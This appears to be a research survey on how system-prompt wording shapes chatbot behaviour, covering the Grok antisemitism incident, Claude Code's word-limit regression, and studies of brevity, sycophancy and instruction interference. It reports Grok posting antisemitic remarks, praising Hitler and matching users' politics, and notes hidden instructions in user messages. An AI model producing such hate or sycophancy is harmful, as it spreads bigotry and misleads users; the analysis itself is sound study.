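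Some of the evidence fits less well. Mowshowitz describes Grok telling a user that Jewish executives dominated Hollywood and that critics accused them of promoting subversive themes, a reply he places before the worst posts. If Grok wrote that reply before the night of 7 July, the old instructions can't have caused it. CBS News reports that Grok sometimes admitted it had misidentified "Cindy Steinberg" and then made further antisemitic remarks in the same conversation. If Grok was matching the tone of the user correcting it, it should have become less hostile, although the earlier hostile posts were still in the thread.

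Copying also leaves part of the content unexplained. The Steinberg post was hateful towards white children, but 80,000 Hours quotes nothing from it about Jews. Grok added the antisemitic remark about her name. The request that tagged Grok may have invited the remark, and Mowshowitz warns that users could hide instructions in their messages, so a screenshot may not show everything Grok read. But a thread can only prompt a meme like that if the model has already learned it or finds it in a search.

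Several critics therefore looked to training for an explanation. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek that xAI had partly trained Grok on X posts, though he also said that a single sentence can "fundamentally change" how such systems respond. In June, Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to use in training and received many falsehoods. CBS News cites a Business Insider investigation that found xAI had told the people reviewing Grok's answers to look for "woke ideology". Read thinks that a prompt edit is rarely enough to change a chatbot's whole personality, and suspects that new training and a poor prompt both contributed.

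Mowshowitz was also sceptical, and was very confident that adding the public line on politically incorrect claims to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not cause anything similar. He wrote before xAI revealed the old instructions, so his argument does not address the three lines the company blamed. He also reports that Wyatt Walls, who studies chatbots' behaviour, noticed that xAI had recently removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and search results. Deleting lines can have side effects too, and in this case it might have made Grok more likely to accept a troll's claims.

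Search may have made the problem worse. 80,000 Hours suggests that Grok, which can look up live posts on X, found screenshots of its own most shocking replies and picked up the persona from them. The surname answers a week later show that this kind of feedback could happen in Grok 4. Feedback wouldn't explain the first bad replies, because no screenshots of them existed yet.

Read adds that Grok may have been imitating Musk. That week, it answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk. Imitation would explain Grok 4's searches better than it would explain the praise of Hitler. Musk's political aims are more relevant to why the instructions existed. A coding error may have restored the line about offending people, but someone at xAI had originally written it on purpose.

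| Proposed cause | What it fits best | What it fits poorly | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored instructions | Sudden start, and only on X | Antisemitic replies that may have come earlier | The same model and threads, with each blamed line present or absent |
| Training | Ready use of antisemitic memes | Sudden start | Older and newer models given the same prompt and threads |
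| Removed cautions or X search | Trust in trolls, spread of the "MechaHitler" name | Obscene replies before the story spread | The same threads with the cautions restored or search off |
| Imitation of Musk | Searches for his posts, the Epstein reply | Praise of Hitler | The same questions with references to xAI removed from the prompt |

These causes could have worked together. The restored instructions very probably triggered the outbreak on 8 July, because nothing else known to have changed fits the timing so well. But they probably had this effect only because the model had learned a lot of extremist material and had only a weak tendency to refuse to repeat it. xAI's phrase "independent of the underlying language model" therefore seems too strong, unless the company meant only that the model hadn't changed that night.

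The public and private versions of Grok may have differed in their model as well as their prompt, which would make comparing them much less useful. Walls suspected that xAI had quietly put Grok 4 on X before its official launch, and 80,000 Hours thinks there is decent evidence that xAI released a new reasoning model early.

Grok's better behaviour after it returned doesn't settle whether the old instructions caused the earlier posts either. xAI deleted those instructions, but it also rebuilt the surrounding system and said that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted. Musk soon shifted his attention to the model itself. According to 80,000 Hours, he announced within hours of the bot's return that xAI would stop trying to solve the problem with a better system prompt, because it was too hard to avoid both extremes. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic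 rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces posts in which he complained that the right "doesn't write very much" and that there was little text in the middle.

### Later tests

Researchers have since examined Grok's prompt and its political behaviour, but there seems to be no published test of the three blamed lines on another company's model. *Don't Change My View* (2025) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It tested a method for detecting ideological bias on the prompt xAI had published for Grok 4 and a second version biased towards a conservative Christian worldview. The method appeared to work on this pair too, so a change of viewpoint can be visible in a model's answers even when the prompt is long and complex. But the paper tested only one altered prompt, which the researchers had deliberately given an ideology, so it provides little evidence about what happens when somebody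 asks only for a blunt or engaging reply.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok still matched its users' politics a year after the incident. Grok was the only system in the audit whose answers about guns followed the political identity a user had shown on abortion. Grok 4.3, tested in July 2026, also accommodated conservative users on abortion but no longer accommodated liberals. Grok had reinforced users' leanings in a similar way in July 2025, so the tendency may come partly from training. The audit can't establish this, because outsiders can't see why xAI's models changed between releases.

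Testing the blamed lines would take little work. Including or omitting each of the three lines gives eight versions of the prompt. A researcher could run them on several current models, using the same mixture of hostile and ordinary threads, and count the hateful replies. If only the version with all three lines produced hateful replies, and only in hostile threads, xAI's explanation would look much stronger. If no version produced them on any model, Grok's training would become a more likely part of the cause.

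According to the 2026 audit, outsiders can no longer query Grok 3. If that was the model on X in July 2025, only xAI could still run the decisive comparison on the original system.

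## Telling an assistant to keep answers short

Long answers take more time to read and cost more to generate, so system prompts often ask for brevity, especially in coding agents. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven such agents, found wording as mild as "Be concise in your responses". An April version of another agent's prompt began with "CRITICAL: Users complain you are too verbose".

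People who tell an assistant to keep answers short are probably thinking of padding, such as a restated question or a closing offer of help. But a model also uses text to work through a problem, and a length limit applies to that text too.

### Claude Code in April 2026

Claude Code uses tool calls to read files, edit code and run tests, and it writes short passages to the user between them. Before releasing Opus 4.7, Anthropic noticed that the model was much wordier than its predecessor. It tried to reduce the wordiness through training, changes to the product's display and changes to the system prompt. It added a line to the prompt telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

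Anthropic tested the prompt internally for several weeks, saw no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating complaints about Claude Code's quality, the company then removed individual lines and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic reverted the prompt on 20 April.

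The exception for tasks needing more detail did not prevent the harm. As written, it covered only final responses, so the 25-word limit had no exception. Even for final responses, the model had to judge whether a task needed more detail, and a model can misjudge when an instruction applies (see "Why an instruction is applied to conversations it was not meant for").

The line also affected models it wasn't written for. Anthropic was preparing for Opus 4.7's wordiness, but it lists Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 among them, and Opus 4.6 users got worse results. Anthropic has since told its developers to restrict such changes to the model they target. "Finding the responsible line and keeping an instruction within its scope" covers this and several other new controls.

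It's hard to say how serious the drop was, because Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or say whether 3 percent is relative or in percentage points. If the model had passed 60 percent of the tasks, a relative drop would leave it at 58.2 percent and a drop in points at 57, and either is small enough to miss. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran Claude Code with Opus 5 three times on the same 45 hard tasks with the same settings. The agent passed 35 or 36 tasks each time, but 4.4 percent of individual results differed between runs. On a test of that size, a 3 percent drop is about one task (see "Why authors and their tests miss the effects" for how many tasks a team would need). Chance is less likely because the drop appeared in two models, but this was one evaluation out of an unstated number.

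Anthropic's account also leaves the cause unclear. The company says the line had an "outsized effect on intelligence", but also that it hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", which it doesn't describe. The line might have done little harm in a different prompt.

Two other faults described in the same report are easy to confuse with this one, but neither involved a system prompt line. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on 4 March and reversed the decision on 7 April. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which it fixed on 10 April. Both problems had ended before the length limit took effect, so users' complaints in March can't have been about the limit, which was active for only four days.

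### Why length can affect ability

A language model writes one token (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time. Each new token depends on the text so far, including what the model has already written. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result in the next step. Otherwise it has to work out the result again internally or do without it.

Suppose a coding agent finds a failing test and writes, "This fails only for dates in February, so the leap-year check is probably wrong. Two other files use the date parser, so I'll leave the parser alone." To cut this from 27 words to under 25, the agent might drop the second sentence. Without that reminder, it could later change the parser and break the two other files.

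There is good evidence that models rely on what they have written. In *SEER*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on programming problems with and without written reasoning. On the hardest set, all six did better with reasoning, by 4 to 21 percentage points. On an easier set, the largest model did slightly better without it. Users also reported that Claude became forgetful and repetitive when Anthropic's deletion bug removed its earlier reasoning. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it "smarter on hard problems", but gives no figures.

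Explanations of how the length limit caused harm are still conjecture. Claude Code's models can reason in a separate thinking section, which the instruction did not mention, so an agent could have put the note about the date parser there. Perhaps the models took the limit as a reason to think less as well, or the visible notes helped in a way that the thinking section did not. Asking a model to be brief may also bring out other traits, as asking it to be friendly does, and one of them could be a tendency to stop checking early.

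The 25-word limit on text between tool calls is a more likely cause than the 100-word limit on final responses, because text between tool calls can influence the next edit, whereas the final response comes after the agent has finished the code. A short final response could still omit a warning that the agent never ran the tests, and in a long session the model reads that response before handling the next request. Anthropic could settle this by testing the two limits separately, but it doesn't report having done so.

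### Less complete answers

*BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of how a request for brevity affects ordinary answers. The researchers wanted a defence against requests that produce enormous outputs, such as one for 1,250 unique riddles, so they added a reminder asking for "a concise, precise response without unnecessary elaboration" to the user's message. To check for side effects, they also added it to 100 ordinary requests, ran each four times with and without the reminder, and had another model judge whether the answers were full, partial or missing.

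| Model | Reduction in length | Full answers, no reminder | Full answers, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29% | 93.2% | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 64% | 90.2% | 76.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 64.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 62.5% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 62.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 86% | 88.5% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 88% | 85.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 93.2% | 54.8% |
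| Gemma 3 4B | 93% | 78.2% | 32.8% |

The loss closely follows the size of the cut. Models that shortened their answers by about two-thirds lost 11 to 16 points, and those that cut more than 85 percent lost 34 to 45. GPT-5 cut the least and lost nothing. Its original answers were also by far the longest, averaging 1,933 tokens, although that count may include hidden reasoning. The same reminder led Gemini 2.5 Flash to cut its average answer from 647 tokens to 51, so an author who tested it only on GPT-5 would not have seen its effect on other models.

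These losses are mostly in completeness. The share of unanswered requests rose by less than two percentage points in every model, and nearly all the lost full answers became partial ones. Feiglin and colleagues call full answers correct, but their scale measures how adequately an answer covers the request, so a judge may mark an answer down just for leaving out detail the user didn't need. Partial answers are probably fine for a list of holiday activities but dangerous for a question about drug interactions. The researchers consider the trade-off acceptable where predictable length matters most. It looks poor for a company that rarely gets requests for very long answers, such as a list of 1,250 riddles.

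### False premises

Brevity can also make answers false. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions with false premises, some based on satirical articles. One was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National won the elections. In the published example, a model names Italy and describes a secret agreement between the two governments, with a code name.

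The researchers gave each model several neutral system prompts and several that asked for short answers, such as "Answer the question briefly". With the short-answer prompts, 11 of the 17 models were significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20 percent. Using several wordings makes it less likely that one odd phrase caused the result.

Dora, who works at Giskard, which made the benchmark, suggests a reason in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (2025). Correcting a false premise usually takes more space than answering the question, because the model has to point out the premise, explain the error and give the right information. A model told to be brief must choose between inventing a short answer and seeming unhelpful.

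A shortage of space is a plausible but incomplete explanation. "There is no such plan" is shorter than most invented answers, so the models had room to reject the premise, but they often didn't. A request for a brief answer may instead imply that an answer exists, or it may lead a model to start answering before it has considered whether the question makes sense. Comparing "Answer briefly" with "Answer briefly, and say so if the question is mistaken" would help to distinguish these explanations from a shortage of space.

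The Phare result is now mainly of historical interest. Companies have replaced the models it tested, and many current models reason before they answer, so they have a chance to notice a false premise even when the reply must be short. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on the leading models of late 2026. Newer work has measured other effects of answer length, including what happens when a user questions an answer.

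### Reconsidering an answer

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small models multiple-choice questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The message contained no evidence either way. The models replied freely up to a fixed limit, and Lee then read off their final choices. One limit was 96 tokens (roughly 75 words) and another was 1,024 (nearly 800 words).

| Model and questions | Reply limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
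|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |

Longer replies did not make these models more steadfast. Qwen3-4B abandoned more of its right answers on MMLU when it had more room, and the other abandonment rates barely moved. What changed was the models' ability to find their own mistakes. With *a* as the model's accuracy before the challenge, *c* as the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* as the share of right answers it abandons, the effect of the challenge is

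change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*

This is positive only if *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, that threshold is about 59 percent with short replies and 76 percent with long ones. The model's initial accuracy was 66 percent, so the same challenge lowered its accuracy with short replies and raised it with long ones.

The result matters for the earlier experiments on sycophancy, where reducing a model's tendency to give in often made it worse at accepting corrections. Lee argues that this conflict comes partly from testing models that can't finish their reasoning. If so, an instruction to keep answers short could cause the same conflict in a product, and users who ask a terse assistant whether it is sure would get less useful answers than they expect.

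Lee, though, imposed a hard limit rather than asking for brevity. Most of the short replies presumably stopped in the middle of an argument, whereas a model told to be brief can fit its argument into a short reply. Being cut off does seem harmful in itself. Even with the 1,024-token limit, Qwen3-4B abandoned 38.7 percent of its right answers when the reply was cut off and 12.4 percent when it was complete, although harder questions probably produced longer replies. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and any separate thinking mode was switched off. The experiment shows that the space available for a reply makes a difference for such models, but a line asking for brevity might have a much smaller effect.

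### Where shorter answers did better

The strongest claim for brevity comes from *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026). Hakim gave 1,485 benchmark problems to 31 models and found 115 on which small models beat large ones. He then asked for brief answers to those 115, such as a solution "in under 50 words" to a mathematics problem. The accuracy of four large models rose from 40.2 to 66.5 percent, while that of three small models fell by 3.1 points. Hakim concludes that large models make errors by elaborating too much. The large models still benefited from some working, since their accuracy was only 61.7 percent when he asked for the final answer alone.

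The gain of 26.3 points says little about what a brevity line would do in a product. Hakim chose the problems because large models had done badly on them with the original prompt, so almost any new prompt was likely to bring an improvement. The 115 problems are 7.7 percent of the total. Even if the whole gain is real, it adds only about 2 points across the full set:

0.077 × 26.3 ≈ 2.0

A loss of 2.2 points on the remaining problems, which Hakim did not retest with the brief prompts, would cancel it.

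The brief prompts changed more than the length of answers. For multiple-choice problems, the original prompt gave only the question and the word "Answer", while the brief one asked for the letter of the chosen option and one sentence of explanation. The scoring program counted an answer as wrong if it couldn't find a letter, so some of the improvement may have come from answers that were easier to score.

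The reading comprehension results support this suspicion. On these questions, the brief prompt did not narrow the gap between large and small models. Hakim's explanation is that the questions require a model to combine several sentences, so elaboration is useful. But this was also the only kind of problem for which the original prompt already fixed the form of the answer, asking for only "Yes" or "No". The "brief" version asked for more text than the original because it requested a reason.

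The mathematics problems are better evidence, since both prompts asked for a solution, but there were only 13 of them. On these problems, large models went from 13.1 points behind the small ones to 7.7 points ahead.

Huang and colleagues avoided the selection problem by testing a system prompt on whole benchmarks. They instructed seven models to reason "as concisely as possible, avoiding redundant or unnecessary steps" while solving programming tasks. Accuracy rose in nine of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, fell in four and stayed the same in one. Most of the changes were small. The largest of the four losses was 5.55 percentage points, or 21 of 378 problems, for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The same model gained slightly on the other benchmark, but its accuracy fell from 63.7 to 55.6 percent in a further test on mathematical programming.

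The line's effect on length varied just as much. It halved the length of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, and the model solved more problems on one benchmark and fewer on the other. It shortened another model's reasoning on one benchmark by only 0.2 percent, so any change in that model's score there could hardly have come from shorter reasoning.

Concise reasoning probably helps most when a model would otherwise ramble. The models in this study could write up to 16,384 tokens per problem, and some often reached that limit without finishing. At least 86 percent of the unfinished answers repeated the same passage in a loop. Much of the finished reasoning was redundant too. When the researchers had GPT-4o condense it to its main steps, less than 10 percent of the tokens remained for most models. They treat this as a rough estimate because they didn't check whether the models could have solved the problems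 with the condensed version.

### When brevity costs accuracy

Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, found that telling models to think deeply made them write about twice as much reasoning, but they did not typically form more hypotheses, gather more evidence or check more results. The researchers also tested an instruction to limit the scope of the work, make the smallest sufficient change and then stop. With this instruction, models working on clearly specified tasks diagnosed the problem and tested their solution as they did without it.

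The same instruction caused trouble when the task was ambiguous. The missing details were in a requirements file elsewhere in the project, and agents told to stop early did not open it. They failed hidden tests in three of five runs, compared with none of five without the instruction. The sample is very small, and three failures spread at random across the ten runs would all fall in the group with the instruction about one time in twelve. The explanation is still convincing because the researchers could see that the agents had not opened the file.

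An instruction to be brief is most likely to reduce accuracy when it removes text or steps that a later decision depends on, such as a coding agent's notes between edits or a model's questioning of a false premise. The risk grows as more is cut, and is probably greater for a model that cannot reason outside its answer. Removing repetition, or an explanation that follows a finished answer, should have little effect on accuracy, though the user may lose a caveat. These effects can't be predicted from the instruction's wording alone, since "be concise" removed less than a third of GPT-5's text but nine-tenths of Gemini's.

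A fixed word limit is especially risky because it stays the same whatever the task. Anthropic has dropped a similar limit, which allowed Claude Code at most "one short line" for a code comment. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, the rule was wrong for some requests, since very complex code can need a longer comment and some users prefer one. The company had accepted those errors because older models wrote too many bad comments without the rule. The new instruction tells Claude to match the "comment density" of the surrounding code. This standard changes with the project, but it relies on the model's judgement, which Anthropic says has improved enough to make the old limit unnecessary.

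## How instructions in the same prompt affect one another

Anthropic's account suggests that the harm from Claude Code's word limits depended partly on other changes to the prompt. If so, testing the limits alone might have shown little harm.

### Why headings do not separate instructions

An instruction under one heading of a system prompt can affect answers on other subjects, even if the writer meant it to apply only to that heading's subject. Before writing each token, a model uses a mechanism called attention to weigh all the text so far and combine information from it. Headings don't block this process, so a line under "Tone" can influence an answer about refunds. It can also change how the model interprets the lines that come after it.

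Lin and Liu (2026), in *Instruction Bleed*, call a heading "a writing convention, not a namespace boundary". Models can still learn to limit an instruction to the subject of its heading, since most text under a heading is about that subject. A heading therefore makes this more likely, but nothing in the model's design guarantees it. Lin and Liu add that the lack of a boundary doesn't prove that any particular prompt has a problem.

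### Contradiction, competition, reinforcement and dilution

Two lines contradict each other when no answer can satisfy both, as with "Always end with a question" and "Never ask the user anything". The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that when a user's own rules conflict with a project's rules, Claude may follow either.

Lines can also conflict in some cases without contradicting each other. "Keep answers under 100 words" and "List every serious side effect" can both be followed for a mild painkiller, but not for a drug with twenty serious side effects. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, call this a soft conflict. Formal rankings of authority offer little help here because lines in one system prompt usually share a level. In the five-level ranking in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*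 (2026), a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level, so someone who adds a patch at the end of a prompt could override an older line without noticing.

Instructions that encourage similar behavior can reinforce one another. "Be warm" and "match the user's mood" could together produce flattery that neither produces alone, and the three lines xAI blamed may have combined in this way. Repeating an instruction seems to have much less effect. In *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026), a second copy raised a word-based measure of compliance from 73.44 to 74.81 percent. In *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026), stating a rule in two places worked less well than stating it only in the better of the two, although placement mattered for only one of the models.

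Dilution means that a model follows each line less reliably as the number of lines grows, even if none of them conflict. For example, a model might follow an instruction to use British spelling when the prompt has five lines but not when it has a hundred.

### Measuring an interaction

To measure an interaction, a tester runs four versions of the prompt on the same tests. If *Y* is the average score, the interaction between lines A and B is

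*I* = *Y*(A and B) − *Y*(A) − *Y*(B) + *Y*(neither)

Suppose an assistant scores 80 with neither line, 79 with either line alone and 72 with both:

*I* = 72 − 79 − 79 + 80 = −6

Each line alone lowers the score by one point, so the score with both would be 78 if the effects added up. Using both lines together lowers it by six more points. A team that tested each line alone would see two small losses and might keep both lines.

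Removing either line from the full prompt raises the score from 72 to 79, so in an ablation each line would appear to lower the score by seven points. Those effects add up to 14 points, but the two lines together lower the score by only eight, because the sum counts their six-point interaction twice.

A prompt with 40 lines contains 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs of lines. To measure every pair by removing lines, a team would need 821 versions of the prompt: the full one, 40 with one line missing and 780 with two missing. This still wouldn't isolate effects that depend on three lines together, and there are 9,880 groups of three.

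*PRISM* (2026) measured all the pairs in a much smaller set of instructions, which told models acting as judges to give more or less weight to six properties of an answer. In the paper's units, interactions were typically 30 to 34 percent as large as the properties' separate effects. That ratio would be about twice as high under the formula above, which scales the terms differently.

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of instruction common in programming tools. Five OpenAI models attempted 164 problems under 27 prompts, covering every combination of output format (free, JSON or XML), role (none, developer or senior expert) and urgency (none, moderate or extreme). For the eight prompts that combined all three kinds, the researchers compared the actual score with the sum of the separate effects, excluding o3-mini from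 this analysis.

| Model | Score with no added instruction | Average interaction | Combinations more than 2 points below prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% | −7.6 points | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | −4.2 points | 5 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2% | +1.7 points | 0 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | +1.3 points | 2 of 8 |

The largest interaction was −12.2 points, when GPT-4o-mini had to write JSON as a senior expert under moderate urgency. The predicted score, based on each instruction's separate effect, was 85.4 percent. The model scored 73.2 percent, almost the same as its 73.8 percent with no added instruction. The JSON and urgency instructions had each raised the score when tested alone, but those gains disappeared in the combination. Six of the eight combinations still scored above 73.8 percent, so the "degradation" that Jadhav and colleagues describe is mostly improvements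 that did not add up when instructions were combined.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. With three instructions, the score for the plain prompt enters the calculation twice, and all eight combinations rely on the same one:

*I* = *Y*(all three) − *Y*(A) − *Y*(B) − *Y*(C) + 2 × *Y*(none)

If chance had lowered GPT-4o-mini's plain score by three points, or about five problems, correcting for this would shrink the average interaction from −7.6 to −1.6. The calculation also combines the effects of pairs of instructions with effects that occur only when all three are present, so it doesn't show which instructions clashed. The results suggest that combined instructions can have effects that separate tests don't predict. They are weaker evidence that combining instructions does harm.

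### A chef in a job-evaluation prompt

Lin and Liu tested whether editing one part of a prompt could affect a decision governed by another part. They used career-ops, an agent that compares job descriptions with a candidate's background. Its instructions are spread across text files, and in this study it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The main measurement was the candidate's match with each job, scored from 1 to 5.

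The researchers made three edits that should not have affected this score:

- Volume: they added a 200-line module for evaluating recipes.
- Content: they added a "Professional Chef" entry to a table of job types, with a note on evaluating culinary work.
- Form: they changed heading levels, emoji and the order of sections without changing the meaning.

The agent evaluated each of 12 job descriptions three times with the original prompt and three times with each edited prompt, for 144 trials in all. None of the jobs were related to cooking.

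| Prompt | Average score | Change | Effect size (*d*) | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.72 | | | |
| Volume | 2.69 | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.19 to +0.11 |
| Content | 2.89 | +0.17 | 0.63 | +0.03 to +0.31 |
| Form | 2.64 | −0.08 | −0.29 | −0.25 to +0.08 |

The effect size *d* is the average change divided by how much the change varied between jobs. Only the content edit had an interval that excluded zero. It raised the score for eight of the 12 jobs, but no edit changed any of the agent's recommendations.

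That is unsurprising for such a small shift. If scores were spread evenly from 1 to 5, adding 0.17 would push about 4 percent of jobs past any given cut-off, or about half a job in a set of 12. The agent also weighs qualities other than the match. Lin and Liu worry that a shift this small can go unnoticed in ordinary checks, which are based on decisions, and still affect many rankings in a system that evaluates thousands of jobs.

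The chef entry was somewhat related to the score. Lin and Liu chose the match score as their main measurement because it depends most directly on the table they edited. A new job type might change how the agent classifies the others, or make an office job look like a better match by contrast with kitchen work. The recipe module was much longer and more clearly separate, and it had no detectable effect. The experiment therefore shows that an entry for one kind of job can affect scores for others, but it is weak evidence that instructions in one part of a prompt affect unrelated parts.

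The statistical evidence is also fragile. With only 12 jobs, a conventional t-test based on the published effect size falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. The interval for the form edit includes a drop larger than the rise from the chef entry, so the study can't rule out an effect of form. It also covers only one agent and one model. Lin and Liu predict that an edit will shift scores on closely related subjects more than on distant ones, and a larger study testing that prediction would be more informative than another single example like the chef entry.

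### Interference with the task

Instructions can also interfere with the user's request. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected tasks that each model could solve. They then turned features of each successful answer into five instructions, on length, keywords, style, method and structure. For example, if a model had solved a problem with two equations, the new prompt might include an instruction to use two equations. The instructions should have been easy to follow, since the model's earlier answer already satisfied them.

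All 21 models still failed some tasks that they had solved before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, keeping 91.4 percent of its successes when averaged across mathematics, code and questions that require several facts. The weakest model kept 64.1 percent. GPT-4.1 mini kept only 50.8 percent of its successes in code, although it scored well on an ordinary instruction-following test.

A longer prompt might cause failures whatever it contains. To check this, the researchers reworded the mathematics problems to be as long as the versions with added instructions. The table shows the percentage of previously solved problems that each model still solved.

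| Model | Longer wording only | Added instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6 | 87.2 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7 | 91.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2 | 90.3 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9 | 89.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5 | 91.3 |

Qi and colleagues call the loss from longer wording negligible, but it averages 5.4 points, about half of the 10.6 points lost with added instructions. The instructions themselves therefore account for roughly five points in mathematics. Some of the original successes were probably so fragile that almost any change to the prompt would have made them fail. The researchers ran the longer-wording control only on mathematics, so nobody knows how much of the larger loss in code is also due to fragile successes.

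Another test required models to include between one and 16 keywords. On average, they included more than 94 percent of the keywords but solved only about 84 percent of the tasks they had solved without this requirement. Most of the loss came with the first five keywords. A prompt author who checked only whether the model followed the instruction would have missed this loss. Some failures were reasoning errors, while others were correct solutions in the wrong form, such as an answer without its units. Models' attention to the instructions was also higher when they failed, but this could be a symptom of difficulty as well as a cause.

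Instructions in the same prompt can interfere with each other. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), models did worse on school mathematics problems when a formatting rule was added, and they were worse at following the rule when they also had to solve the problems.

In *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built 1,000 system prompts by randomly combining up to 30 components. They used these prompts to test three small models in five languages on mathematics, academic knowledge and moral judgement, then used a regression to estimate how each type of component was related to accuracy.

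| Type of component | Example | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | "Let's think step by step." | +0.026 |
| Emotion | "This is important to my career." | +0.021 |
| Scenario | "You will receive a $200 tip if you answer correctly." | +0.012 |
| Role | "You are a mathematician." | −0.015 |
| Behaviour | "Ask follow-up questions before answering." | −0.021 |
| Style | "Write a humorous answer." | −0.047 |
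| Mixing languages | "Use English for technical terms when necessary." | −0.122 |

Instructions about safety, jailbreaks and general good qualities had no significant relation to accuracy. The researchers saw models prioritize style over the question, sometimes with unnatural or off-topic reasoning. Each component appeared with many random combinations of others, so the estimates describe its average effect in a prompt with many instructions better than a test of one line alone would. But the regression only adds up the effects of the component types, so it can't show which types interact. The random prompts also combine instructions that companies would rarely use together, such as a request for jokes in a mathematics tool.

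### How compliance falls as instructions multiply

If a model follows each of seven instructions 90 percent of the time, and its failures are independent, it follows all seven in only 48 percent of answers (0.9⁷). Adding instructions can therefore make a prompt unreliable even if the model follows each one fairly well.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found that failures do come close to being independent. She gave 15 models between one and 12 rules that a program could check, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. GPT-5.5 did best, but it followed every rule less than half the time once there were seven. Claude Opus 4.7 reached that point at six rules, and 12 of the 15 models at three or fewer. Averaged over all models, the share of individual rules followed when there were *k* of them was close to

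72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

Each new rule diluted the others, making the average rule about 8 percent less likely to succeed. Vasileva found almost no pairs of rules that failed together unusually often, except those that depend on the same feature, such as the number of sentences. But her software had already removed incompatible combinations, so the result is weak evidence about conflicts in real prompts.

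Elder and colleagues at IBM attribute part of the decline to conflict between instructions. Llama-3.3-70B followed 88 percent of instructions when given two and 66 percent when given ten, while the average conflict score rose from 0.24 to 2.03. But the score adds up results from every pair, and ten instructions form many more pairs than two. Dividing the score by the number of pairs each instruction belongs to gives about 0.23 in every case. Chance would produce roughly the same result, since a model that follows each instruction 88 percent of the time would miss at least one of two in 23 percent of answers. The data therefore fit Vasileva's explanation better than that of Elder and colleagues.

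Models almost never follow every rule in a long list. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules. By 80 rules, no model produced an answer that followed all of them, regardless of the list's format or whether it was in the system prompt or the user's message. A model could still follow most of the rules and get this result. If it followed 95 percent of them, it would get all 80 right less than 2 percent of the time, and Eliav collected only 20 answers per setting.

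The share of rules a model follows is more informative for a company. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews earlier work in which the best of 20 models in 2025 followed 68 percent of 500 instructions, each to include a given word. Kutomanov also had GPT-4o mini replace certain words in a meaningless text. The model could apply 37 or 38 replacement rules with 95 percent accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. The number of rules that apply at once seems to matter as well as the total.

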